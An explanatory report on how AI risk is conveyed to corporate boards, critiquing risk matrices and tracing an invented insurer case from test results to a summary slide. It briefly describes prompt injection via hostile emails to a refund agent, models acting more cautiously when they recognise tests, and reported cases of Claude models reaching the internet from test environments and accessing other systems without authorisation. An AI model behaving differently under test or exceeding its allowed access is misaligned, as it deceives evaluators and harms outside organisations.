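# What board-level reporting on AI risk conveys to directors

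## How information about AI risk reaches a board

A board of directors is the small group that oversees a company on behalf of its owners. In most companies the shareholders elect them. Directors appoint the chief executive, approve the strategy and the accounts, and can dismiss management, meaning the chief executive and the executives below, who run the business. When a company buys or builds artificial intelligence, its directors become responsible for overseeing what could go wrong with it, and they learn about these risks mostly from papers that management writes for them.

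### A part-time body with a long reading list

Most directors have other jobs or sit on other boards. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025), a report for the National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, found that the average board of a US listed company has about ten people. It also found that independent directors spend more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from under 250 a decade earlier. Spencer Stuart's *Director pulse survey* (2024) gave a lower figure of 242 hours. Even the higher figure is only about six hours a week for acquisitions, executive pay, the accounts, strategy and everything else.

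Directors spend much of that time on the board pack, the set of papers they receive before a meeting. According to Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, the average pack at a business with a turnover above £500 million runs to 294 pages. Directors read about 30 pages an hour and spend three to four hours on each pack. Board Intelligence sells software for board papers, so it has an interest in finding them too long. But if its figures are roughly right, a director reads 90 to 120 pages and skims or skips the rest.

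Companies respond by shortening board papers. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) describes research among corporate secretaries, who organise a board's meetings and papers. At half of the organisations, directors had said that the papers were too long. One interviewee required a summary of one or two pages for most topics, and another said that nothing reached the agenda unless the corporate secretary put it there. People who write about AI for a board are therefore under pressure to write less, and someone else decides whether the board sees their work.

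Boards also divide the work among committees. The audit committee, typically four directors, oversees the accounts and the auditors, and in many companies it also oversees how the company handles risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that US law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since 2002. Banks and other financial firms often have a separate risk committee. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI, assigns AI risk to the audit committee when that risk is part of enterprise risk management, the company-wide process of listing and ranking risks. Only 17% of boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, have a technology committee.

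None of these committees has its own laboratory. Directors can question executives, talk to staff and hire advisers, but they will only ask for a missing test result if they suspect that somebody ran the test. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, observes that boards have historically depended on management even to define what information they receive, and expects AI tools to narrow the gap by giving directors their own analysis. The tools may well do this with public information, but they will not help with an internal result that nobody put in the board pack. Campos and colleagues warn that information is also lost well below the board, because managers at each level have reasons to pass good news upward, and that even senior executives may receive only a small fraction of the information relevant to a decision. They do not measure the effect,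 though it will surprise few people who have worked in a large organisation.

### The formats

The basic document is the risk register, a company's list of identified risks, with an owner, scores and controls for each. A control is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter, an approval step or a locked door. For each entry, most registers estimate both the inherent risk, before any controls are counted, and the residual risk that remains after them. The difference between the two is the company's own estimate of how much its controls reduce the risk.

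Directors judge the residual figure against the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that the board has said it will accept. Many companies express appetite in words ("low appetite for data loss"), which leaves much room for argument about whether a given risk falls within it. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to adopt a stricter measure called a risk tolerance, a numerical level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

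A risk matrix, or heat map, is a grid of likelihood against impact, often five rows by five columns, with cells coloured to show priority. In McKinsey's panel discussion *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, the company director Manjula Talreja recalled a security chief presenting one on cyber risk to an audit committee, and added that, in her view, "those days are gone" with AI. Red-amber-green (RAG) status is a simpler format, a three-colour label showing whether a risk or measure is acceptable, needs attention or is unacceptable. A verbal rating uses a word, such as "low" or "likely", in place of a number.

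A key risk indicator is a measured quantity with a preset limit that triggers action or escalation. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must protect the model to a stated security level to keep the risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They concede that nobody can yet link test scores to damage with much confidence. Even so, a director who reads a score of 58% against a limit of 60% can see how close the model is to the limit, which an amber rating would not show.

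### Who checks the controls

Companies usually check controls in three layers, which risk managers call the three lines. The first is the people who run a control, such as the engineers who maintain a filter. The second is a risk or compliance team, which checks that the engineers do what they claim to do. The third is internal audit, which is separate from both. Its staff are employees, but they report to the audit committee and can investigate any process in the company, including the risk team's.

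Internal audit gives directors at least one source of information that does not pass through the executives responsible for the risk. However, auditors can confirm that staff followed the scoring procedure without learning whether the score was right. Campos and colleagues point out that auditors may also lack the expertise to assess technical risks, which is why many industries also bring in outside specialists.

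The largest AI developers have recently accepted a version of this arrangement in principle. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. It creates no legal duty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who counts as independent, and that readers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection still holds, and it applies as much to a director reading an auditor's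 one-line conclusion as to a customer.

### One risk, from test result to slide

An invented case shows how the formats fit together. An insurer plans to let an AI agent read customers' emails, look up their records and issue refunds. The risk is that an attacker hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them. Real companies use different scales and numbers of steps, so the case can show where information can go missing but not measure how often this happens.

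Information about AI risk begins with a safety evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that bears on possible harm. In one example, two security testers send an AI agent 200 hostile emails, and three of them work. The lead tester reports an attack success rate of 1.5% but leaves out the number of emails and the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The testers wrote every email in English, copied known attacks, left out attachments, and ran every test with the supplier's safety filter on, but they record these details only in notes that stay in their folder.

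A risk analyst then converts the 1.5% into an expected number of successful attacks a year. Using the log of past phishing attempts, the analyst guesses that the agent will receive 48 hostile emails a year, which gives 48 × 0.015, or about 0.7 successful attacks. The full interval gives a range of 0.15 to 2.1. An engineer objects that attackers will send far more emails once they discover that the agent reading the inbox can issue refunds. At ten times the volume, the insurer should expect about seven successful attacks a year. The analyst considers this speculative, keeps the estimate of 48, and passes on the 0.7 figure without mentioning the objection.

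The next step is to assign a likelihood score on the insurer's five-point scale, where 3 means an event once in two to ten years, 4 means between once in two years and once a year, and 5 means more often than that. An estimate of 0.7 a year therefore scores 4. The interval that the tester left out covers scores of 3, 4 and 5, but the form takes only one score, and by this stage nobody filling it in knows that there was an interval.

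To set the impact score, the analyst meets with the finance and legal teams. Most successful attacks would cost the company a refund of a few hundred pounds. A rare one might expose the entire customer file, which the finance team estimates would cost £30 million. The group compromises on a score of 4, which stands for a loss of £1 million to £10 million, although none of them expects a loss of that size.

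Multiplying the two scores gives an inherent risk of 16, which is red. (Whether it makes sense to multiply ranks is a separate question.) The analyst then adjusts for controls: the supplier's filter, a clerk who approves refunds above £200, and a monthly review of the logs. The manager who owns these controls rates them "effective", which under the company's rules takes two points off likelihood. No one has measured how often the clerk catches a bad refund. The filter was also on during the test, so the 1.5% already includes its benefit, and the analyst has counted it twice. This mistake is easy to make without having seen the test conditions.

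The residual score is 2 × 4, or 8. The insurer colours scores of 15 and above red, 6 to 12 amber and anything lower green, so the cell is amber. But the evidence in the testers' folder would have supported other scores. An analyst who started from a likelihood of 3 and took off two points would have reached a score of 4, which is green. One who started from 5 and took off only one point, because most of the controls were untested, would have reached 16, which is red.

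The register holds 140 risks, but the board pack has room for only ten. The risk team therefore combines the email agent with a pricing model and a tool for screening job applicants, and the summary slide lists them as "AI and automation: amber, stable". "Stable" means that the score has not changed since last quarter, which would also be true if nobody had repeated the test. The slide does not show that the testers never tried attachments, other languages or newer attacks, and a director cannot tell from it that the entry concerns refunds.

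Some of this loss is harmless, since directors have no use for 200 emails. It matters if the missing facts would have changed what a director did, and here they might have. A further test with 2,000 emails could take a few days, and if the rate held at 1.5%, it would shrink the interval to roughly 1% to 2%. A director who knew how wide the range was could reasonably ask for that test before launch, but a report of "amber, stable" gives them no particular reason to.

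### What is harder about AI

The insurer would have much of this trouble with any new risk, but AI makes it worse in some specific ways, starting with the shortage of past losses. A motor insurer can check its estimates against a long record of claims. Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues cite that figure as a model for AI, but note that no AI developer had set its own limit in such terms. The analyst who guessed 48 hostile emails had no comparable record to check the guess against, and may not have one for years.

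A quarterly board report can easily describe a model that the company has stopped using. Suppliers replace models within months, and a developer can make an existing model more capable without retraining it, by connecting it to new tools or changing its instructions. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their evaluations during training and after release. Board reporting is slower to adapt. On a McKinsey panel, Deneen DeFiore, the security chief of United Airlines, contrasted quarterly risk reports with AI principles that a company may need to revisit weekly or daily.

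Another difficulty is that some AI models can pick up cues that a test scenario is artificial, and may then act more cautiously than they would in ordinary use. If so, a low failure rate is evidence of how the model behaves under test and perhaps little else. Running more tests would not fix this, since 20,000 recognisable test cases would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test. This is probably a minor concern for the insurer, which is worried about outsiders tricking the agent. It matters much more when evaluators want to know whether a model would itself deceive people or misuse its access.

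### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

That last concern applies mainly to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. Their boards and the insurer's board both oversee "AI risk", but the phrase covers rather different things. A company that uses AI faces risks such as leaked data, bad decisions, lawsuits and dependence on a supplier. These harms mostly affect the company or its customers, and an impact scale in pounds measures them fairly well.

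At a frontier AI company, evaluators also ask whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it could escape its developers' control. The victims might have no connection to the company. An impact scale that stops at "threatens the survival of the business" would give a bankruptcy and a mass-casualty attack the same rating. This is an extreme case of range compression, in which risks of very different sizes are rated the same. Dangerous events can also happen before a product launch. Mascellino mentions four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. A risk register that covers only the period after release would miss such events.

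Companies that use AI also depend on its developers for information about risk. The insurer did not build its agent's model and cannot inspect the training, so for anything beyond its own 200 emails it relies on what the developer publishes, which is already a summary. Desai advises executives who choose AI suppliers to find out who assessed a system, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they excluded. If the executives do not ask, their directors will be reading a summary of the developer's summary, and neither will show what the assessors excluded.

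### Where a report can fail

The format of a report may give a director who reads "amber, stable" the wrong idea, as when a form with one box turned a range of likelihoods into a 4. The director may also misinterpret the rating, since one director takes amber to mean that staff have the matter in hand and another takes it as a request to intervene. Or the information may never have entered the process, as with the attachments that nobody tested, in which case neither a better chart nor a more attentive director would have helped.

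A board report on AI risk can be judged by whether its format preserves the information put into it, whether readers understand what it shows, and whether it contains the right information. Arithmetic can answer much of the question about format. Testing whether readers understand a report takes experiments, and there seems to be no published experiment in which sitting directors read real AI risk reports, so the evidence has to come from studies of other readers and other topics. Whether a report contained the right information usually becomes clear only afterwards, when an inquiry or a court compares what staff knew with what the directors received.

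## What the arithmetic of a risk matrix preserves and loses

The insurer's email agent went from red to amber through a few steps of arithmetic on its scores, and checking what such steps do to a risk takes little knowledge of AI. Most later critics rely on the analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). National and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt risk matrices, but Cox found little research on whether they improved decisions. Cox examined when the colour of a cell matches the size of the risks inside it.

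### Which colourings are consistent

Cox measures the size of a risk by multiplying its probability by its consequence. A 10% chance a year of losing £1 million is the same size as a 1% chance a year of losing £10 million, because both have an expected loss of £100,000 a year. On a graph with consequence along the bottom and probability up the side, risks of the same size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because the loss must be larger when the probability is smaller. The cells of a matrix are rectangles, so their edges cannot follow such a curve, and every cell mixes larger and smaller risks.

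Since some error is unavoidable, Cox starts with an undemanding condition called weak consistency, which requires only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green cell. Amber risks may overlap in size with red or green ones.

Even this rules out many designs. Suppose a red cell and a green cell share an edge. The equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge slopes down across both cells, so part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it. Some green risks are then larger than some red ones. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through the proofs, gives a similar argument for the bottom row and left column of the grid. The row includes probabilities down to zero and the column includes losses down to zero, so every cell in them contains some tiny risks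 and none can be red.

Cox adds two further conditions. Betweenness requires that a small rise in probability and impact not move a risk from green to red without passing through amber, which isn't possible on a two-by-two grid. Consistent colouring requires that risks of equal size have the same colour. This isn't fully possible on any grid, so Cox applies it only to red and green, and allows amber only where a cell lies between the two or contains risks that overlap in size with those in both.

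Together, the conditions leave a designer almost no choice of colouring. The left column and bottom row must be entirely green, and the second column and the second row from the bottom can contain no red. A three-by-three grid has one permitted colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has one, with four red cells in that corner. A five-by-five grid with evenly spaced scales has two, according to Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

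The green bottom row is awkward for AI reporting because it holds the rarest events of every severity, including the worst. If a company colours the catastrophic end of that row red to keep it in directors' view, the matrix violates weak consistency. If the company leaves it green, the board pack shows a possible mass-casualty event as acceptable because someone put it in the lowest likelihood band.

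The insurer's colours would pass the test of weak consistency if both of its scales ran in five equal steps from zero to a known maximum. With the largest possible risk set at 1, the largest green risk would be 0.2 and the smallest red one 0.32. But the insurer's top impact band starts at £10 million and has no ceiling. Suppose its lowest likelihood band covers events that happen less than once a century. An event that costs £1 billion once in 200 years has an expected loss of £5 million a year but scores 1 × 5, which is green. An event that costs £1 million once in two years has an expected loss of only £500,000 a year but scores 4 × 4, which is red. No choice of colours can fix this while the top impact band has no ceiling, and the worst AI risks all belong in that band.

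### Range compression and reversed ranks

Many matrices use bands that each cover a factor of ten. In the cell for a probability of 1% to 10% a year and a loss of $10 million to $100 million, the expected loss ranges from $0.1 million a year (1% of $10 million) to $10 million a year (10% of $100 million). Risks that differ by a factor of 100 can therefore get the same rating. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guide for people who manage the safety of military equipment, makes the same point. This is range compression, and it occurs even when none of the bands are open-ended.

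The same grid can also put two risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $90 million has an expected loss of $8.1 million, nearly seven times the $1.21 million expected loss from an 11% chance of losing $11 million. But 11% falls in the next likelihood band, so the grid ranks the smaller risk higher.

A risk matrix can also underrate frequent small losses. Krisper retells an example in which Cox applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so the weekly leak ranks higher because each spill is larger. But the hourly spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Similarly, a register that scores the impact of each mistake will underrate an AI agent that makes a trivial mistake in thousands of conversations a day.

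How often a matrix orders risks correctly depends on which risks a company has. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, perhaps less than 10%. The permitted three-by-three grid does little better, because it reliably orders only pairs of one red and one green risk. It has five green cells and one red, so these make up about 12% of pairs if risks are spread evenly across the grid. A pair with only one amber risk may be in the wrong order, and two risks of the same colour are not ordered.

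Rank errors matter more because directors do not see the whole risk register. The insurer's board pack has room for only ten entries, so an error near the cut-off can keep directors from seeing a risk at all.

### When the severe harms are the rare ones

Cox's most serious result is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. In that case, its ratings can put risks in the wrong order more often than a coin toss would.

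*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) gives an example in which a risk matrix ranks risks worse than chance. Severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1 and are split into low and high at 0.5. A risk that is high on both is rated "high", one that is low on both is rated "low", and the rest are rated "medium". Suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A risk with severity 0.7 then has a frequency of 0.05, so its size (severity times frequency) is 0.035, and it is rated medium. A risk with severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so its size is 0.14, four times as large, but it is rated low. In this example every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the matrix puts all such pairs in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

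Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, of the settings where people use matrices, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events. AI developers probably fit this pattern well. Wrong answers are common and mostly do little harm, while serious help with a biological weapon would be rare and terrible, and developers make it rarer still by aiming their strongest safeguards at it. Likelihood and severity are therefore more likely to be negatively correlated in the residual ratings that directors usually see than in the inherent ratings.

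Negative correlation does not guarantee bad rankings, however. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's claim on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirmed the complaint about range compression. But every infection rated medium was a larger risk than every infection rated low. A reversal appeared only after the researchers generated four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 on the same curve was rated low. So a reversal can occur with realistic numbers. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic AI harms, so a developer cannot run the same check on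 its own risk register.

The blood data also give reason to doubt Cox's measure of risk, frequency times severity. HIV has a risk of 0.1, while TT virus, which Vatanpour and colleagues put in their mildest category of harm, has a risk of 3 because it is so common. Few patients would consider TT virus the greater worry. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that probability and outcome are not enough to define a risk, because one also has to know how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. A company worth £500 million can survive a guaranteed loss of £10 million but not a loss of £1 billion, although a 1% chance of the larger loss has the same expected loss.

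A defender of matrices could use Wall's point to justify colouring a rare catastrophe red. The colour could reasonably show how much the board minds the event, but Cox's geometry would still apply. If the impact axis measured how much directors mind each loss, a smaller probability would still need a worse outcome to compensate. The equal-risk curves would still slope downwards, and red and green cells still could not share an edge. Wall also insists that the decision maker choose the colours. If the risk team chose them, they reflect the risk team's preferences.

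### Multiplying ranks

The insurer multiplied 4 by 4 to get 16, but the two 4s are ranks, not a probability and a loss. Krisper uses the psychologist Stanley Stevens's classification of scales to explain the problem. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, shows only the order of items. Fourth place doesn't mean taking twice as long as second, and the runners' times can't be calculated from their places. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as distance or probability, where twice the number means twice the quantity. Few people would try to multiply "likely" by "major", but the same operation looks valid when a form replaces both words with 4s.

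Multiplying scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. In another of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, giving a product of 6. A plane leaks 100 litres every six months and scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, giving a product of 4. The car therefore ranks higher, although the plane loses more oil, at 200 litres a year. Krisper puts the car's annual loss at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the gap between the two is larger than the example claims.

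Arithmetic on scores is valid in one special case, when every band on both axes covers a factor of ten. Each extra point then means ten times the probability or ten times the loss, so the scores behave like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the probability by the loss. The Ministry of Defence guide reproduces such a matrix from the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency.

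Multiplying the scores in such a matrix pushes rare catastrophes down the list. Suppose that a likelihood score of 1 means about one in 10,000 a year and a score of 3 means about one in 100, while an impact score of 3 means about $100 million and a score of 5 means about $10 billion. A catastrophe with scores of 1 and 5 then has the same expected loss as a middling risk with scores of 3 and 3, $1 million a year. Adding the scores gives both risks a 6, but multiplying them gives the catastrophe a 5 and the middling risk a 9, which are green and amber in the insurer's colour scheme. The bias comes entirely from multiplying the scores, since both risks are scored correctly.

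Adding a risk's two scores can give different priorities from multiplying them, and practitioners do not always notice. A risk with scores of 1 and 5 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 3 when the scores are added (6 against 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 against 6). *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), a risk consultant's defence of the method, adds the scores and wrongly claims that multiplying them would give the same priorities.

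The insurer's deduction for controls has a related flaw. "Effective" controls take two points off likelihood, but the insurer's bands are not equally wide. Lowering a 5 to a 3 could mean little more than halving the number of successful attacks, while lowering a 4 to a 2 means cutting it to a fifth or less. Rating the same filter and the same clerk "effective" therefore implies a different amount of protection depending on the risk's initial likelihood score.

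### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

These errors also appear in matrices that professionals have published. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) searched a database of oil and gas papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. Thirty remained after it excluded papers from before 2000, those that did not both recommend matrices as best practice and show one, and repeated examples. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, the colours could give a rare, very large loss a lower priority than a set of smaller risks. In the paper's illustration, an amber risk has an expected loss of $12.5 million, while none of the red ones exceeds $11.25 million.

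Definitions also varied. One paper used "frequent" for events that happen more than once a year, and another for events that happen more than once in ten years.

Thomas and colleagues then used two scoring conventions, which should be interchangeable, on a published drilling example with three possible outcomes. Most companies give the worst category the highest number, but five of the 30 papers gave it the lowest, so a small product means a serious risk.

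| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked 1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranked 2nd) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranked 2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranked 3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranked 3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranked 1st) |

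The more common convention ranks the blowout last, and reversing the numbers ranks it first. The blowout is also the largest risk by the expected losses in the table, which use the middle of each band and assume $50 million for the blowout. That $50 million may be far too low, since the top band has no ceiling. Thomas and colleagues note that the band would cover a loss of $50 billion, the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo well blowout, as well as one just over $20 million.

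They also varied the width of the bands on one axis at a time, and the ranking of the three outcomes changed in three of the four combinations of axis and scoring direction. There is no accepted rule for setting the widths, so two careful companies could rank the same three risks differently.

Thomas and colleagues measured distorted distances with the "lie factor", which the statistician Edward Tufte used to criticise misleading charts. It is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in the score. In the drilling matrix, moving from an impact score of 3 to 4 raises the score by a third, while the loss at the middle of the band rises by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, giving a lie factor of 11.4. Nine papers contained enough detail for the calculation, and the worst had an average lie factor of 5,935 on its probability axis.

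Thomas and colleagues conclude that nobody can correct these flaws, but this goes further than their evidence supports. The reversal in the table comes from multiplying the scores. If one adds them instead, severe fluid loss comes first and the other two tie, whichever end of the scale is worst. That ranking is still wrong by expected loss, but it no longer depends on the numbering. A high lie factor is to be expected from any scale with tenfold bands, including those on which addition is valid. It misleads readers who think a 4 is a third worse than a 3, but not those who know that each step means ten times as much. The study covers matrices printed in engineering papers, not board packs. It shows that specialists who recommend the method often build it badly, which makes similar faults in corporate registers likely.

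### Controls that fail together

Even a well-built matrix requires an estimate of residual likelihood, which depends on how the controls work in combination. Suppose an AI developer has two safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, and each misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, the second safeguard catches 90% of what gets past the first, and 1% of requests get through. If both miss exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. A risk register can list both cases as "two effective controls" and lower the risk score by the same amount.

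The share of attacks that gets past two safeguards equals the first safeguard's miss rate times the second's miss rate on attacks the first has already missed. A company may never measure that second rate, because it is rarely needed for reports on individual controls. Even a weak correlation between the two safeguards' failures matters. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when their failures are independent, 1.9% when the correlation is 0.1, and 5.5% when it is 0.5.

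Krisper describes how the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a manufacturer divide a demanding safety requirement between subsystems only if they are independent, redundant and diverse, so that a common cause cannot disable them all. AI safeguards may often fall short of that. Two filters built on the same underlying model, or trained on the same collection of past attacks, are likely to have the same weaknesses, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for a request that gets through both. Testers can check for shared weaknesses by running the second safeguard on the attacks that beat the first. The insurer could run this test by taking the attacks that get through its filter, mixing them with ordinary refund requests, and passing them all to the clerk.

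The matrix also doesn't show whether risks depend on each other. Suppose a company runs ten AI tools, each with a 5% chance a year of a serious failure. If they fail independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten use the same supplier's model and would fail because of the same flaw, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together. Directors would see ten dots in the same cell either way. The Ministry of Defence guide warns that matrices treat issues one at a time and give no view of total exposure.

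The guide also describes "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one risk into several that each look milder. The insurer expected about 0.7 successful attacks a year. If its analyst split that risk into eight equal entries, one for each type of hostile email, each would have an expected rate of about 0.09 a year, below the threshold of once in ten years for a likelihood score of 3. Eight amber entries would replace one red entry, although the insurer would still expect the same number of attacks.

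### What the defenders can answer

Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. Talbot quotes Cox's remark that matrices are "too widespread (and convenient)" to make giving them up attractive. A note that the top band has no ceiling, or that a risk lies just below a boundary, would warn a director against reading too much into the colour. But it would not recover the difference between $0.1 million and $10 million inside a single cell, and it would take up space, which the matrix is usually meant to save.

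Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, proposes logarithmic axes, on which each band covers the same multiple, and argues that they separate hazards of very different sizes better than evenly spaced axes do. On a matrix where every band covers a factor of ten and has both a floor and a ceiling, a company could add the likelihood and severity scores. If one cell's total is then at least two points higher than another's, every risk in it is at least as large as every risk in the other. A five-by-five grid could therefore colour totals up to 4 green, 5 amber, and 6 or more red without breaking weak consistency. A rare catastrophe scoring 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity would be red, which Cox's theorem rules out when the bottom row extends down to zero.

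This does avoid part of the theorem, but it has drawbacks. Fifteen of the 25 cells would be red, which may be more than a board can usefully attend to. The developer would also have to commit to a minimum probability for its worst case, though often no one can honestly claim more than "very unlikely". And cells whose totals differ by one point can still be in the wrong order, as the 9% and 11% risks were.

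Other designs try to show uncertainty. *Safety Risk Matrices* suggests plotting a risk with error bars instead of a single point, and *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews several similar proposals. Error bars would have helped the insurer's directors a good deal, because a bar across three likelihood bands would have shown that the testers had not determined the rate precisely. Error bars would not reduce range compression, which affects a risk even when its size is known exactly.

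Talbot defends risk matrices because they get people to discuss a risk, and the discussion may be worth more than the rating. Talbot also argues that a matrix is usually only one input to a decision, and that most of the flaws Cox lists appear only when a company uses a matrix on its own. Talbot wants every entry to name the asset at risk, the source of the threat, the event and the consequence, so that separate teams would reach similar scores. The entry "AI and automation" does not meet that standard. Talbot helped to build software that produces risk matrices, but much of the argument is sensible.

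Clear definitions address Cox's complaint that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings. They do not change the matrix's geometry, so two teams can agree on the cells for the 9% and 11% risks and still rank them in the wrong order. Talbot fairly replies that it hardly matters whether a risk comes third or fourth on a list of ten, but it does matter whether a risk comes tenth or eleventh when the board sees only ten. The discussion takes place in a workshop that directors do not attend. The engineer objected there that attackers would send far more emails, but the rating in the board pack was still "amber, stable".

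The most convincing defence of risk matrices is limited to their use as a coarse early sift, to pick out the issues that need closer study. The Ministry of Defence guide recommends them for this purpose and advises against using one as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly want matrix ratings to inform decisions without driving them. Neither the theorems nor the oil industry study counts against a first sift that somebody follows up with numbers. By the guide's standard, though, a coloured cell should never be all that directors receive about an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Where a company has estimates, it can print them next to the colour in the same table row. A director who could compare "9% a year, $90 million" with "11% a year, $11 million" would see that the matrix had ranked the two risks the wrong way round.

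## Experiments on how readers understand matrices, colours and words

A risk matrix with tenfold bands can rank risks fairly well, but only for readers who know that each step up the scale means ten times as much. Critics of risk matrices have mostly studied their arithmetic. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) noted in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that almost nobody had run experiments on how people perceive and use the matrices, and they conducted two such experiments.

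### Reading the axes

The researchers took their matrix from the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible national emergencies. The 2017 edition labelled its likelihood bands 1 to 5, as most corporate registers do. But the probabilities those labels represent rise about fivefold at each step: less than 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and more than 25%.

In the first experiment, 1,426 adults, matched to the UK population by age and sex, answered questions online about invented flood risks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four formats: a standard grid, a grid with square cells, a "logarithmic" grid whose cells grow towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They told everyone that each step up meant a flood was five times more likely or five times worse.

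Eight easy questions checked whether people could read the format, such as which of two risks was more likely. Eighteen harder questions asked them to compare risks or the effects of reducing those risks. Suppose flood defences cut one town's risk from 10% to 2% a year and another's from 0.5% to 0.1%. The first town's risk falls by 8 percentage points and the second's by only 0.4, but both move down one row, so a reader who assumes the rows are evenly spaced would think the reductions are equal.

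People with the standard grid got an average of 6.8 of the 8 easy questions right, but only 7.6 of the 18 harder ones. Random guessing on the harder questions would have averaged 5, because six of them offered six answers and the other twelve offered three. People with the standard grid did not score significantly higher than those with the paragraph of text, who averaged 7.2. People with the logarithmic grid averaged 7.75, which was only just significantly higher than the text group's score.

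The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels. Half of the participants saw the usual 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which rise at the same rate as the risks. The researchers also varied whether the key, which explains each level, stood apart from the grid or text or was built into it. These are the average scores out of 18:

| Labels | Key | Standard grid | Logarithmic grid | Text |
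|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Overall, the new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, roughly doubling its margin over the score expected from guessing. Some of that gain is trivial, because readers asked how many times likelier one risk is than another could divide one number by the other, such as 625 by 125. But when Sutherland and colleagues removed those questions, a standard measure of effect size fell only from 0.41 to 0.34.

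The most likely explanation is that people read 1 to 5 as an evenly spaced scale even after being told otherwise. This is an inference, because the published results are total scores and do not show which wrong answers people chose. It is consistent with a survey of professional ecologists in the United States, cited by Sutherland and colleagues, in which 56% of respondents correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary axes.

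The table also suggests that the number labels matter more than the grid. A plain sentence with the 1 to 625 labels and a separate key scored 10.91, compared with 7.60 for a standard grid with the usual labels. A company without room for a redesigned heat map could get most of the benefit by changing the labels.

The new labels would also correct some of the arithmetic. If a rare catastrophe (1 × 625) and a middling risk (25 × 25) have the same expected loss, multiplying their labels gives them the same score, but multiplying their ranks does not. This works only if each impact band is five times worse than the one below it. The experimenters could stipulate this, but a company would have to show it, which would be hard for harms such as lost public trust. A label of 625 may also make a rough guess look precise. Sutherland and colleagues accept that danger but think vague words are a greater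 one.

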